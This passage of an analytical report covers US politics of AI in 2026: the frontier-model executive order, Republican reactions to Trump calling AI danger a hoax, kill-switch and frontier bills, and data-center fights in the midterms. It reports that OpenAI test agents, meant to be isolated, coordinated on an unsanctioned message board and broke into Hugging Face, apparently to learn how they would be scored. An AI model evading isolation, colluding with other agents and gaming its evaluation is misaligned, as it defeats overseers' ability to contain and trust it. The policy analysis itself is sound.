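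Lennett is right about the basic design, since testing was voluntary in both the May draft and the final order. Even the cut from 90 days to 30 may be smaller than it looks. The 30 days end when a developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners", which for a model like Mythos happens well before public release. News reports of the May draft describe the 90 days only as running up to release. The final text's explicit ban on licensing, which The Washington Times (2026) singled out, addresses the worry that Politico attributed to Sacks. A future president could still revoke the order and write a stricter one, just as Trump revoked Biden's and wrote a looser one.

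The rest of the order deals mostly with cybersecurity. It directs agencies to strengthen their own defenses and give state and local authorities better access to AI tools for theirs, and it directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*). Officials had until August 1 to design the testing arrangements. Participation is voluntary for companies, as was the safety accord that Trump announced with AI executives in September.

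## Republican reactions when Trump called AI danger a hoax

On September 14, 2026, seven weeks before the midterm elections, Trump called the dangers of AI a hoax. Until then he had mostly attacked AI rules as a burden on American companies, so Republicans could agree with him about the rules and still say that the dangers were real. Now any Republican who took the dangers seriously had to contradict him.

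### The warnings and Trump's reply

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the testers would score them.

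In early September, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly voiced fears about AI. A senior Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at roughly 10 percent, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). The figure is a personal judgment that no experiment can check, but even if it is ten times too high, the chance of extinction would still be 1 percent, and no government would accept that risk from a power plant.

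WPLG's *Lawmakers pay growing attention to AI risks* (2026) reported that by September 11 some lawmakers were warning about AI risks while Trump largely dismissed the concerns. The next day, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said the industry must slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours, and Elon Musk added his support, according to Stanciuc's *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026).

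Trump answered in a Truth Social post on September 14. He called an AI takeover, the destruction of humanity "and all other things bad" a hoax, no different from the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. He predicted that AI and data centers would do more for the economy than oil, gold or the internet. He wrote that President Xi had just announced that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way.

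Trump's comparison of the AI warnings to Russia and impeachment was a strong elite cue. His supporters remember both as attacks on him by his enemies, and he was asking them to see the warnings the same way, which required no evidence about the technology. The closest he came to an argument was asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He evidently meant this as a reason for suspicion, but the simplest explanation for their call is that they believe the danger is real, which undermines his claim.

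*Trump bashes AI regulations as rift in Congress widens* (Boudreaux, 2026) quotes another post from the same day, in which Trump wrote that the only "guardrails" AI needed were "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies. Trump is partly right about existing power, since fraud and hacking laws apply to AI companies too. But hacking laws may require proof of intent, which would be hard to find in a case like the Hugging Face attack.

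### The Republicans who contradicted Trump

More than a dozen Republican lawmakers told MS NOW, a cable news network with a mostly liberal audience, that they took the risks of AI seriously, and Raw Story relayed several of their comments. Senator Kevin Cramer of North Dakota called Trump's stance "the least popular position in America". Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina said, "It's not a hoax," and suggested that whoever was telling Trump otherwise should look at what Anthropic and other companies had seen. Two House members who usually support Trump also disagreed with him. Ralph Norman of South Carolina said he did not see the concerns as a hoax, and Jeff Van Drew of New Jersey said lawmakers should not be "cavalier" about them.

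Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana called the danger "the Terminator risk" and said that AI systems might become something like "an independent species" that did not share human values and no longer worked for people. Safety researchers use the term "loss of control" for nearly the same idea. Hawley and Representative Nick Langworthy of New York argued that Congress had a legitimate role in regulating AI.

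"More than a dozen" is a small share of the about 270 Republicans in Congress. Reporters do not question lawmakers at random, and members who agreed with Trump had little reason to stop and talk, so the number is a poor guide to how many Republicans disagreed with him. It is better evidence that disagreeing had become fairly safe, because Norman and Van Drew do not habitually rebel, yet they let a hostile network use their names.

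The dissenters also disagreed with Trump about different things. Cramer's remark was about popularity, and a senator could make it while privately agreeing with Trump. Norman and Van Drew denied that the danger was fake, which does not commit them to any particular law. Tillis rejected the word "hoax" but wanted the companies to act before Congress did. He told Roll Call that the industry needed "a kind of Manhattan Project" to work out how to regulate itself and impose consequences on firms that broke the rules, and that Congress could then write some of this into law. Most of the quoted dissenters could have voted against S. 2938, Hawley's bill for compulsory federal testing, without contradicting their statements.

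Tillis was retiring, so he had no Republican primary to fear. Representative Chip Roy of Texas was also leaving Congress in January. Boudreaux named Roy and Hawley as two of the few Republicans urging caution about the speed of AI development.

The subject does not seem to have been urgent for the rest of the party. Several Republican senators told Roll Call that they had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch on September 15, the day after Trump's posts.

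### How Speaker Johnson defended the president

House Speaker Mike Johnson defended Trump by interpreting his remark narrowly. According to Raw Story, Johnson said the president meant only that "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years". He added that with the election 49 days away, someone creates a catastrophe and "the media gets spun up".

Trump's claim was broader than Johnson's, since he had included "all other things bad" in the hoax. But even Johnson's narrower version does not answer the warning. A researcher who gives extinction a 10 percent chance would agree with him that people will probably not all be dead in ten years. The disagreement is about how much to do about an unlikely disaster, which Johnson did not address. His point about timing is fairer. Democrats were using the issue in the campaign, and a reporter or voter could reasonably wonder how much of the alarm would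 last beyond November, although the break-in at Hugging Face had happened in July.

Johnson had sounded more open to guardrails before Trump posted. On Sunday, September 13, he wrote that "we all have a sense of urgency to create guardrails" and that the key was to design them carefully. By Tuesday he was saying of the companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate." He had already warned on Sunday against smothering American innovation, so only his emphasis had changed. This slight shift is the only visible sign in those few days of a leader moving toward Trump after the post.

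Arguing for self-regulation, Johnson told reporters that the companies should slow down if they wanted to, but that the country could not have a moratorium because it would lose its edge to China. But if every leading American company slowed down voluntarily, that edge would shrink just as much as under a government order. If competition with China is a reason to reject a moratorium, Johnson should have objected to Amodei's proposal as well.

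Other House Republicans repeated Trump's accusations more directly. On the day of his posts, Republicans on the House Science Committee publicized their investigation into possible foreign influence behind opposition to data centers. The committee's leaders, Brian Babin of Texas and Rich McCormick of Georgia, shared the message, which did not address whether anyone could lose control of an AI model.

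### "Rent-seeking by giant companies"

A week later, several Republicans gave a different reason for ignoring the warnings, saying that the companies were after money. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (September 23, 2026) quotes three senators on the subject.

Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, said he had heard "an awful lot of what appeared to be rent-seeking by giant companies", meaning that they wanted the government to give them profits they could not win by competing. He had made much the same charge in 2024. Rick Scott of Florida said that when he was governor, people asked him for regulation "all the time", and that they meant they wanted no competition. Ted Budd of North Carolina wondered whether the companies were creating demand for security products they planned to sell.

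Trump and Cruz both found the companies' request for regulation suspicious, but for contradictory reasons. Trump thought the rules would ruin the firms that asked for them, while Cruz thought they would make those firms rich. Trump and Scott also disagreed about whether such requests are unusual. Scott said they happened all the time. Trump's view was closer to that of Rahm Emanuel, a Democrat who was Barack Obama's chief of staff, who told the Associated Press that no industry or chief executive had ever asked him for regulation. Scott is closer to the truth, at least about AI, since Altman had asked a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 for an agency to license powerful models.

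Scott also objected that anyone with a family "shouldn't be building something that's going to kill your family", implying that the builders would stop if they believed their own warnings. But a company can believe the warnings and carry on because it expects a less careful rival to build the same thing if it stops alone. That is why Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. This explanation is convenient for the companies that offer it, since each can keep working and blame the others. It is also an argument for a law, which would bind all of them at once.

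Budd saw no need to slow down while China was not doing so, but he wanted the companies to focus "their engineering effort on safety", a less dismissive position than the headline suggests. Other lawmakers also argued about China on camera that week, in a Fox News report that the Maryland radio station WFMD reposted as *AI safety scare sparks Cap Hill fight over guardrails* (2026).

### Holdouts, converts and loyalists

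The table sorts the Republicans who spoke or acted that month. "Loyalist" means anyone who sided with Trump after his posts, whatever their reason.

| Group | Lawmakers | Why they belong there |
|---|---|---|
| Holdouts | Hawley, Thune | Both proposed federal AI rules in 2023 and were still working on them, though Thune's are much lighter |
| Converts | None clearly | Nobody named here argued for deregulation and then publicly renounced it |
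| Loyalists | Johnson, Cruz, Scott, Budd, Babin, McCormick | They opposed a slowdown, questioned the companies' motives or repeated Trump's charges |
| Dissenters without a documented reversal | Kennedy, Tillis, Cramer, Norman, Van Drew, Langworthy, Roy | They rejected the word "hoax", urged caution or defended a role for Congress |
| Hard to place | Rand Paul, Jay Obernolte | Paul blocked a safety bill but took superintelligence seriously; Obernolte wants federal duties and fewer state laws |

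Kennedy is nearly a holdout. In 2023 he joined Democrat Brian Schatz on a bill to label AI-generated content, but that bill addressed deception, and labeling is a much milder measure than a shutdown mechanism for frontier AI.

Some of the House members might count as converts under a looser definition. Norman, Van Drew, Langworthy and Roy all voted in May 2025 for the tax bill that contained a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. But they were voting on Trump's whole domestic program, and Marjorie Taylor Greene said afterward that she had not known the moratorium was in the bill. The vote is weak evidence that they ever supported AI deregulation, so their September remarks do little to show that they changed position.

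Cruz may have become more open to AI regulation. In 2024 he opposed the AI bill that Thune had written with Democrat Amy Klobuchar, but in 2026 he was helping them negotiate its successor. If he voted for binding safety duties, his change of mind would matter more than any other senator's, because his committee handles such bills. But the negotiators had not released a text, and Cruz had been trying since 2025 to override state AI laws. He may have joined the negotiations mainly because a federal bill could do that.

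### Kennedy's kill switch

Two days after Trump's posts, Kennedy tried to get the Senate to pass his AI Emergency Button Act in a single evening. The bill would require anyone who sells an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a way to shut it down. The company, not the government, would decide when to use it. Kennedy's worst case was recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system makes itself more capable and uses each gain to redesign itself again, until nobody can control it.

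He asked for unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill without a committee vote, a debate or a roll call if no senator objects. The ordinary route is much slower because the majority leader has to give the bill several days of floor time and find 60 votes to end debate. Kennedy had said in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) that an AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and probably also in the weeks after them. He thought his own idea was the only one with a chance in the near term.

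Rand Paul of Kentucky objected. According to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), he said Congress should understand the technology before imposing broad requirements, and that an open-ended mandate could apply to search engines and medical software. "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" he asked. He offered to set up a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI and possible safeguards, but Kennedy refused because he thought another study would only cause more delay.

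Paul had a good case on procedure. The next day he told reporters that regulating "an entire industry" in a single day on the Senate floor would be "crazy", as WFMD's *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI 'kill switch'* (2026) reported. His example of the doctors is weaker, since Kennedy spoke of advanced models, and a threshold based on computing power, like the one in S. 2938, would exclude most medical software. A better objection from the same example would be that many ordinary products run on a few frontier models, so a company that switched one off would also disable whatever hospitals and banks had built on it. Lawmakers would need to plan for that before requiring a kill switch.

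It is also unclear how much a switch would help. A company that runs a model on its own computers can already cut the power, so the rule would matter most for systems that are harder to reach, such as a model whose weights other people have downloaded. Someone also has to notice the trouble in time. When many agents work and communicate unobserved, as they did before the attack on Hugging Face, the damage may happen before anyone uses the switch. A company also has a financial reason to hesitate, since it loses customers every hour the system is shut down.

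A House bill by Democrat Ted Lieu of California and Republican Nathaniel Moran of Texas would also require a kill switch in powerful frontier models, but it would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, according to Roll Call. That makes it a better safeguard. It also makes the bill harder for a Republican to support, because it gives a federal agency power over private companies' products. Kennedy's bill left that power out, and he still could not get it past his own party.

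Touchberry (2026), in *John Kennedy's AI 'kill switch' bill killed by Rand Paul*, described the episode as Congress's latest failed attempt to advance AI legislation. Trump's signal probably did not cause this failure. Paul is a libertarian who often defies the president, he gave his own reasons, and he offered to study a danger that Trump had just called imaginary. The Senate never voted, so there is no record of who would have supported the bill. The best available evidence about Kennedy's colleagues is his own estimate, given to Fox News, that there was "no appetite in my caucus" to do anything.

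### The Frontier Act and the House recess

The most comprehensive House proposal was the Frontier Act, by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, who had released a draft AI bill in June. It would require developers of large frontier models to publish a plan for managing the models' risks, including how they assess whether a model could pose a "catastrophic risk". In return, it would override state laws on AI development for three years.

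The duty to publish is close to what Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, had proposed in the bill that the White House called unfixable in February. By September a California Republican was sponsoring much the same requirement in Congress. His bill would also override state rules for three years, which addressed Trump's main complaint. Some safety advocates and Democrats did not support the bill because they did not want to give up stronger state laws for it. Three years is a long time in AI, and a state that found the published plans inadequate could do little about it until the override ended.

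Trahan presented the bill at the Pro-Human Assembly on September 15. She said it should "just be the start" and would make the Commerce Department responsible for safety, in public view, rather than the national security agencies. The day before, House Minority Leader Hakeem Jeffries had cited her work as an example of what Democrats were doing on AI. This was natural seven weeks before an election, but it also gave Republicans a reason to regard the bill as Democratic, even though it had a Republican sponsor.

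The Frontier Act did not get a vote that month because Speaker Johnson and his allies decide what comes to the House floor. Johnson had signaled that the House would not act on AI before its recess, which CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* said would last until early November. A group of House Democrats asked him to delay the recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards. He did not delay it, but the House passed a bill that week on the electricity costs of data centers.

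House members can bypass the Speaker and force a vote if 218 of them sign a discharge petition. Because the Republican majority was narrow, the sponsors would have needed only a few Republican signatures if every Democrat signed, but that was unlikely because the bill would override state laws. So the House dissenters whom MS NOW quoted never had to decide whether to defy their leaders in a vote.

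Smaller bipartisan efforts continued. Republican Russell Fry of South Carolina and Democrat Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia founded a caucus for small AI businesses, which planned to start work on a federal framework. Solender reported that Lieu had privately asked Democratic leaders to create a bipartisan select committee on AI if they won the House. Paul had offered Kennedy a similar committee in the Senate.

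### The stalled Senate talks and the voluntary accord

The Senate talks had the most powerful Republican backers. Majority Leader Thune said on September 15 that he was still working with Klobuchar on what he considered the "right approach", but he was not sure it would get any traction. The new bill was to build on the one they had moved through the Commerce Committee in the previous Congress.

The next step would have been a markup, where a committee amends a bill and votes on sending it to the full Senate. Cruz, as chairman, decides when to hold one. Republicans had a majority on his committee and could have approved a bill alone, but it would then have needed Democratic votes to reach 60 on the floor, so Cruz wanted an agreement first. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, was not part of the negotiations. She opposed a light-touch approach and did not want a weak federal standard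 to override state laws.

Two weeks later the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that without a bipartisan agreement "any markup would have to be during a lame duck", the session between the November election and the start of the new Congress. He said this frustrated him. Given his comments about rent-seeking a week earlier, he may have been less frustrated than he said, but Klobuchar gave the same account of the state of the talks.

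Trump's opposition made agreement harder, because any bill would need his signature or two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. Democrats also disagreed with Republicans, and with one another, about state laws, and the Senate had little time. Rick Scott listed for the Associated Press what Congress had still not finished, including a budget, and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, told the same reporters that Congress never acts until it has "a holy heck moment". His party thought that moment had already come, but most Republican leaders disagreed after looking at the same incidents and warnings.

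Johnson said on September 15 that he and Trump were summoning AI executives to the White House, and on September 29 Trump announced a voluntary safety accord with them. Johnson, Tillis and other Republicans had asked for this approach, in which the industry would act first and Congress would not have to vote. It was an odd thing for Trump to want two weeks after he had called the danger a hoax. He either thought there was something to guard against or thought that enough voters believed there was.

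A voluntary accord can start at once, while a law may take years, and companies may find it embarrassing to back out of a public promise. But no court can fine a company for leaving the accord. Warner had raised a related objection on September 14, when he said the companies' earlier pledges to regulate themselves did not "meet this moment". The accord also gave undecided Republicans a reason to see how it worked before supporting anything compulsory, though Hawley announced his liability proposal the same day as the accord.

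The lame-duck session that Cruz had mentioned began after the Republicans lost both chambers. S. 2938 had not come to a vote by early December. That bill, Kennedy's bill, the Frontier Act and the Lieu-Moran bill will all expire in January 2027 unless both chambers pass them first.

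## Data centers, the 2026 midterms and Hawley's call for a construction pause

On November 11, 2026, eight days after Republicans lost both chambers of Congress, Hawley became the first Republican senator to call for a federal moratorium on data centers, according to *In first for a GOP senator, Hawley calls for data center moratorium* (Merino, 2026). He listed the moratorium among the things he wanted his party to do in its last six weeks of controlling the Senate.

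Data centers were the most visible AI issue of the campaign. But most complaints concerned electricity bills, water and land, so a Republican who turned against data centers had not necessarily changed his mind about AI safety.

### How a data center can raise other customers' bills

A utility builds power lines and substations, then recovers the cost from its customers over many years. Suppose a utility's grid costs $200 million a year and its customers use 4 million megawatt-hours of electricity. If everyone pays the same rate, the grid charge is $50 per megawatt-hour, and a household that uses 10 megawatt-hours a year pays $500.

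A company then plans a data center that will use another 1 million megawatt-hours a year. The utility has to build new lines for it, which add $60 million a year to the cost of the grid. The effect on the household depends on who pays:

| What happens | Grid charge per megawatt-hour | Household's yearly charge |
|---|---|---|
| No data center | $50 | $500 |
| All customers share the cost of the new lines | $52 | $520 |
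| The data center pays for the new lines and also pays the ordinary charge | $40 | $400 |
| The utility builds the lines, but the data center never opens | $65 | $650 |
| The data center makes its own power and stays off the grid | $50 | $500 |

A data center does not always raise bills. If the new lines cost less than $50 million a year, the household would pay less than before even if everyone shared the cost, because the data center would also help pay for the old lines. The household fares worst if the forecast turns out to be wrong. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Rushed HB 646 is ‘Opposite of Customer Protection’* warns that inflated forecasts lead to unnecessary transmission lines, and recommends letting large customers pay for grid upgrades upfront.

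The example leaves out the price of the electricity itself. In many regional markets, the most expensive power plant needed in a given hour sets the price for everyone, so a large new customer can raise that price. Customers also pay to keep enough plants available for the hours of highest demand. If the data center raised these costs by $5 per megawatt-hour, the household would pay another $50 a year, even if the data center had paid for every new line.

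The actual effect varies by place, and Congress lacks good national figures. Hawley and Democrat Elizabeth Warren wrote to the federal Energy Information Administration to support its review of how data centers affect the grid, according to the Washington Examiner's *Republican AI push hits internal resistance over data centers*.

### Hawley's GRID Act

Hawley was already skeptical of data centers about a year before the midterms. KRPS's *As more data centers come to Missouri* (October 2025) reported that he doubted their economic benefits, which put him at odds with Missouri's Republican governor, Mike Kehoe.

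In February 2026, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to take data centers off the grid. The U.S. Senate's *GRID Act* (2026) would cover private data centers that need 20 megawatts or more. Starting 180 days after enactment, no company could build or run one unless all the center's power, including backup power, came from sources separate from the grid.

Existing data centers could stay connected for ten years, but only with a federal certificate, renewed every year, that they did not raise other customers' rates. A center that did raise rates could still get the certificate by paying credits to cover the increase. The minimum fine would be $1 million a day, as in Hawley's bill on testing advanced AI. Companies would also have to disclose their land purchases, their expected power and water use, and any discounts or tax breaks related to their utility service.

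The bill would protect households from the cost of new lines, but it would also stop new data centers from helping to pay for existing lines. In the example, the household would keep paying $500, instead of the $400 it would pay if a data center connected to the grid and covered its full costs. People living nearby might get a power plant along with the data center. The sponsors gave up these possible savings for a rule that officials can check by seeing whether a building is connected to the grid, which is easier than calculating its effect on everyone's rates.

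### Husted's Ratepayer Protection Act

Republican Jon Husted of Ohio led the Senate effort for a milder bill, the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would leave data centers on the grid. Newsweek describes it as ensuring that technology companies pay for the power generation and infrastructure their data centers need. But Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026) explains that states would only have to consider such standards. They would have one year to begin and two years to finish, and could then reject the standards.

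The House passed the bill 417 to 3. On September 17, Democrat Martin Heinrich blocked Husted's attempt to pass it in the Senate by unanimous consent. Two weeks later, a vote to take it up failed 57 to 43, three short of the 60 it needed, although four Democrats supported it. Trump said he would have signed the bill, which would have written parts of his own voluntary pledge into law.

Majority Leader John Thune accused Democrats of wanting to deny Republicans a win in an election year. Chuck Schumer called the bill "toothless" and said his party wanted a law requiring data centers to cover their own costs. Both were probably right, since the bill would not have guaranteed anyone a lower utility bill, but nearly every House Democrat had voted for it and Husted was in a close race. *Senate Democrats Block Data Center Bill*, a post by Goddard (2026), quotes Punchbowl News as saying that Democrats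 had to choose between looking bad for blocking the bill and giving Husted a victory on the defining issue of his campaign.

Ohio's other Republican senator, Bernie Moreno, said more bluntly in September that the federal government would tax away data center subsidies if companies kept taking them and states kept giving them. Husted's office would not say whether he agreed, according to States Newsroom's *Ohio US Senator calls to end data center subsidies* (2026).

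### Local, state and national moratoriums

Roger Marshall, a Republican senator from Kansas, preferred to let counties decide. In July he told Semafor that several dozen Kansas counties had paused data center construction and that he supported them. County moratoriums suit conservatives who want decisions made locally, and they deal directly with noise, water and land. They do little to prevent higher power prices, since a data center in the next county may draw on the same regional market.

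Some Republicans had gone further in the states. In February, Spotlight PA (2026) counted at least half a dozen states, including Oklahoma and Georgia, where Republicans had backed or led bills to temporarily ban data center construction. None of the bills had become law by then. New York, which has a Democratic governor, adopted a one-year moratorium in July. *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (Long and Webb, 2026) reported fears in the industry that other Democrats would follow.

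The most surprising moratorium came from Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, who had once called his state "the epicenter of AI development". In September he stopped approvals of new data center projects. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called this a scam, saying he would probably lift the moratorium right after the election. Abbott lost, and the state lifted it in November, as Hawking (2026) reported in *Texas Lifts Short-Lived Data Center Moratorium Despite Clear Public Opposition*. Abbott's moratorium shows that a Republican official could quickly turn against data centers under pressure from voters, though the change might not reflect his convictions.

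Hawley's call for a national moratorium was a change for him too, since it would block data centers even in towns that wanted them. According to ArcaMax, he had earlier told reporters that local voters should decide which data centers to accept, and that federal rules should apply to those.

Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Bernie Sanders had already introduced a moratorium bill. Trump's interior secretary, Doug Burgum, compared such a pause to waving a "surrender flag" to China, and the Democrat John Fetterman called it "China First". The economist Matt Hasan told Newsweek that Hawley had identified a real problem but that a national moratorium was "a blunt and economically costly response". Hasan wanted developers to pay the extra costs they cause.

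A moratorium could also be used to get developers to pay. In August, Senator Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat, proposed a statewide pause with exceptions for projects that would not raise bills, pollute, or depend on secret agreements. Developers could still build if they met these conditions, so his plan is closer to Hasan's than the word "moratorium" suggests.

### Did data centers move votes?

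Voters in 10 states decided dozens of local measures on data centers on November 3. Opponents of development won 40 of the 41 contests counted by Ballotpedia, an election website (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) used a wider count and found that opponents won 46 of 47 contests, with about 73% of roughly 260,000 votes. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80% voted to overturn the rezoning of land for a data center, even though the developer's deal had reportedly fallen through months earlier.

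Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas in the votes on local data center measures. These votes are the best evidence that opposition to data centers crosses party lines. But they covered a tiny part of the electorate, often in places where someone was already trying to build one.

It is much harder to tell whether data centers changed votes for Congress, because the polls seem to contradict one another. Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, found that AI came last among the reasons people gave for their vote, at 1%. Yet in an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). The results probably differ because the pollsters asked different questions. Voters who can rate each issue separately may call many of them major, but those who have to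 name one reason will usually choose a larger issue. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue.

Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) relied on the second kind of question. Lundry said the election was about affordability, and data centers were the part of it that voters could see. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), published in the AI newsletter Transformer, Hashim also concluded that AI did not decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Hashim and Lundry have the better argument, since CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republicans opposed a new data center in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates.

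The data center issue probably helped Democrats somewhat. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reported that Democrats had a 21-point advantage on data centers among voters in battleground areas. Climate Power, which published the poll, wanted such a result, and people can prefer one party on an issue without changing their vote because of it.

### How candidates fared, race by race

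AI-focused political groups spent $72.3 million on the 2026 elections, by Gage's count. The groups fall into three camps. Leading the Future, with money from Andreessen, Horowitz and OpenAI's president, wants few rules. The Public First network, whose largest known donor is Anthropic, supports candidates of both parties who favor safety rules. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, with support from technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors, attack candidates they consider too friendly to the industry.

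| Race | Republican's record or image on AI | Involvement of AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio, Senate | Jon Husted courted data centers as lieutenant governor, then led the Ratepayer Protection Act | Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together opposed him | Lost to Sherrod Brown |
| South Carolina, Senate | Opponent's ads called Darline Graham "Data Center Darline" | Leading the Future backed her | Lost to Annie Andrews |
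| Kansas, Senate | Roger Marshall supported county moratoriums | Tomorrow Together opposed him | Lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Pete Ricketts cosponsored Hawley's bill on children's chatbots | Public First backed him | Won |
| Iowa, Senate | Newsweek rated Ashley Hinson an AI "booster" | Alliance for a Better Future, a pro-AI group, backed her | Lost |
| Florida's 25th district, House | Scott Singer had the support of a safety group | Public First backed Singer, and Leading the Future backed Democrat Jared Moskowitz | Moskowitz won |

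South Carolina is the most plausible case of data centers affecting a result. A Republican senator lost a very conservative state after her opponent made data centers a central theme and Leading the Future spent millions to help her. But Marshall took nearly the opposite position on data centers in Kansas, another conservative state, and also lost. Abbott lost in Texas despite his moratorium.

Party seems to have mattered more than AI policy. Four Democrats whom Public First supported won House races, while four Republicans it supported lost. In Florida, a Democrat backed by the industry beat a Republican backed by a safety group. All ten people the attack groups targeted lost (their lists total 11 names because Husted was on both), but nine were Republicans in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of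 the Democratic wave.

Public First nevertheless called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", as Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The industry did lose most of the competitive races it spent money on, but the safety groups also failed to show that a Republican gains votes by supporting AI rules, which they would need to do to win over more of the party.

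In an early count, Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were AI boosters. The figure means little without the share of boosters among Republicans who won.

Data centers may have mattered more in elections for governor, since governors can do more about them. Democrats who took hard-line positions on data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, courted data centers for years but imposed new restrictions in August, according to Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026), and he won another term.

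### How Republicans explained the defeat

Some Republicans had blamed data centers before voting began. In August, according to Newsweek, the party's Senate campaign committee called data centers "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck" in a private memo to AI companies and warned that his defeat could weaken support for data centers nationwide. The committee had a reason to exaggerate, since it wanted the companies to take the problem seriously, but it was not trying to discredit the industry.

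Hawley had similarly told E&E News that if Congress did not protect people from higher energy costs, voters would make sure politicians got the message. "It'll probably be unpleasant," he said. After the election, he could present his moratorium as the answer to a warning his party had ignored.

Hashim noted that some other Republicans were already starting to blame Trump the day after the vote, and Bannon predicted an "internal civil war". Buchanan's poll suggested that AI did not explain the result, though respondents asked which industries Democrats should crack down on named AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. Republicans who accept Buchanan's figures can conclude that the party needs to lower prices, and may leave its AI policy alone. Those who blame Trump have more freedom to oppose him on AI, but no particular reason to begin with that issue.

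### What followed Hawley's proposal

By early December, there was no public sign that Hawley's proposal had led to a bill, a hearing or the support of a second Republican senator. Newsweek named Marshall and Husted as possible Republican allies, but both had just lost their seats and neither had supported a national pause.

Democrats took up the idea more readily. On November 17, leading and incoming House Democrats called for a national moratorium, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Sanders, an independent, had already told Democrats that there were "no more excuses". Hawley may therefore find more partners in the new Congress, though he will be in the minority. Their support could also make the moratorium look like a Democratic policy, as happened with AI safety rules in 2024.

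Hashim expected up to 56 Democrats in the new Senate, so they might need only four Republicans to reach 60 votes. Trump could still veto the bill. Investors were taking possible state and local pauses seriously even without a federal law. The day after the election, Goldman Sachs warned that short-term moratoriums could affect about 45% of the planned expansion in American data center capacity.

### Is opposition to data centers concern about AI safety?

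The backlash can be read most simply as a dispute over prices and land. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, reported that supporters of the local measures were worried about energy bills, land use and local control. Neither the GRID Act nor Husted's bill limits what a company does with its computers, so a company whose data center has its own power plant could train a model of any size without outside testing.

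If this reading is right, a law that made developers pay their full costs would satisfy many opponents. The household in the example would save $100 a year, and a town might welcome a data center that also paid local taxes and the cost of its water supply. Republicans could then return to their earlier enthusiasm for AI without reconsidering safety rules.

Cost-sharing probably would not end the opposition, because some of it has little to do with money. In Buchanan's focus groups, people called data centers "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works", and some wondered whether the centers would expand surveillance. When he explained that data centers support services such as GPS and Netflix, participants replied that those already worked fine. Persily linked the hostility to an older distrust of technology companies and to AI executives' own warnings about job losses and other risks.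 Lundry's figures also suggest a broader dislike, since opponents did best, averaging 81%, in advisory votes on whether people wanted data centers in their area at all.

These broader worries are mostly about jobs, privacy and powerful companies, and few concern an AI system escaping human control. They fit the populist case against the technology industry, which Tucker Carlson had been making in his programs on data centers. Data centers may be the only part of AI that a town can vote on, so people may use the vote to express fears about AI that zoning rules cannot address.

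In Congress, too, a lawmaker's position on data centers seems to be a poor guide to his position on AI safety. In Newsweek's ratings, the average Republican and Democrat were close on safety but far apart on data centers, where Republicans scored 3.64 and Democrats 1.97 on a scale from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster). The ratings combine votes with public statements, and it is easy to make a statement in favor of safety, so they may overstate Republicans' willingness to pass safety rules.

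Hawley worries about both electricity bills and loss of control over AI. He wrote the GRID Act, and he opened an investigation of OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face. A long national moratorium would slow the growth of the computing power that companies use to train frontier models, so someone who fears loss of control has a reason to support it even if it would not lower anyone's bill. But it would be an indirect safety measure, because companies could still train more powerful models in their existing data centers or build new data centers abroad, and nobody would have to test those models.

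## What Republican voters think, and whether they follow party leaders on AI

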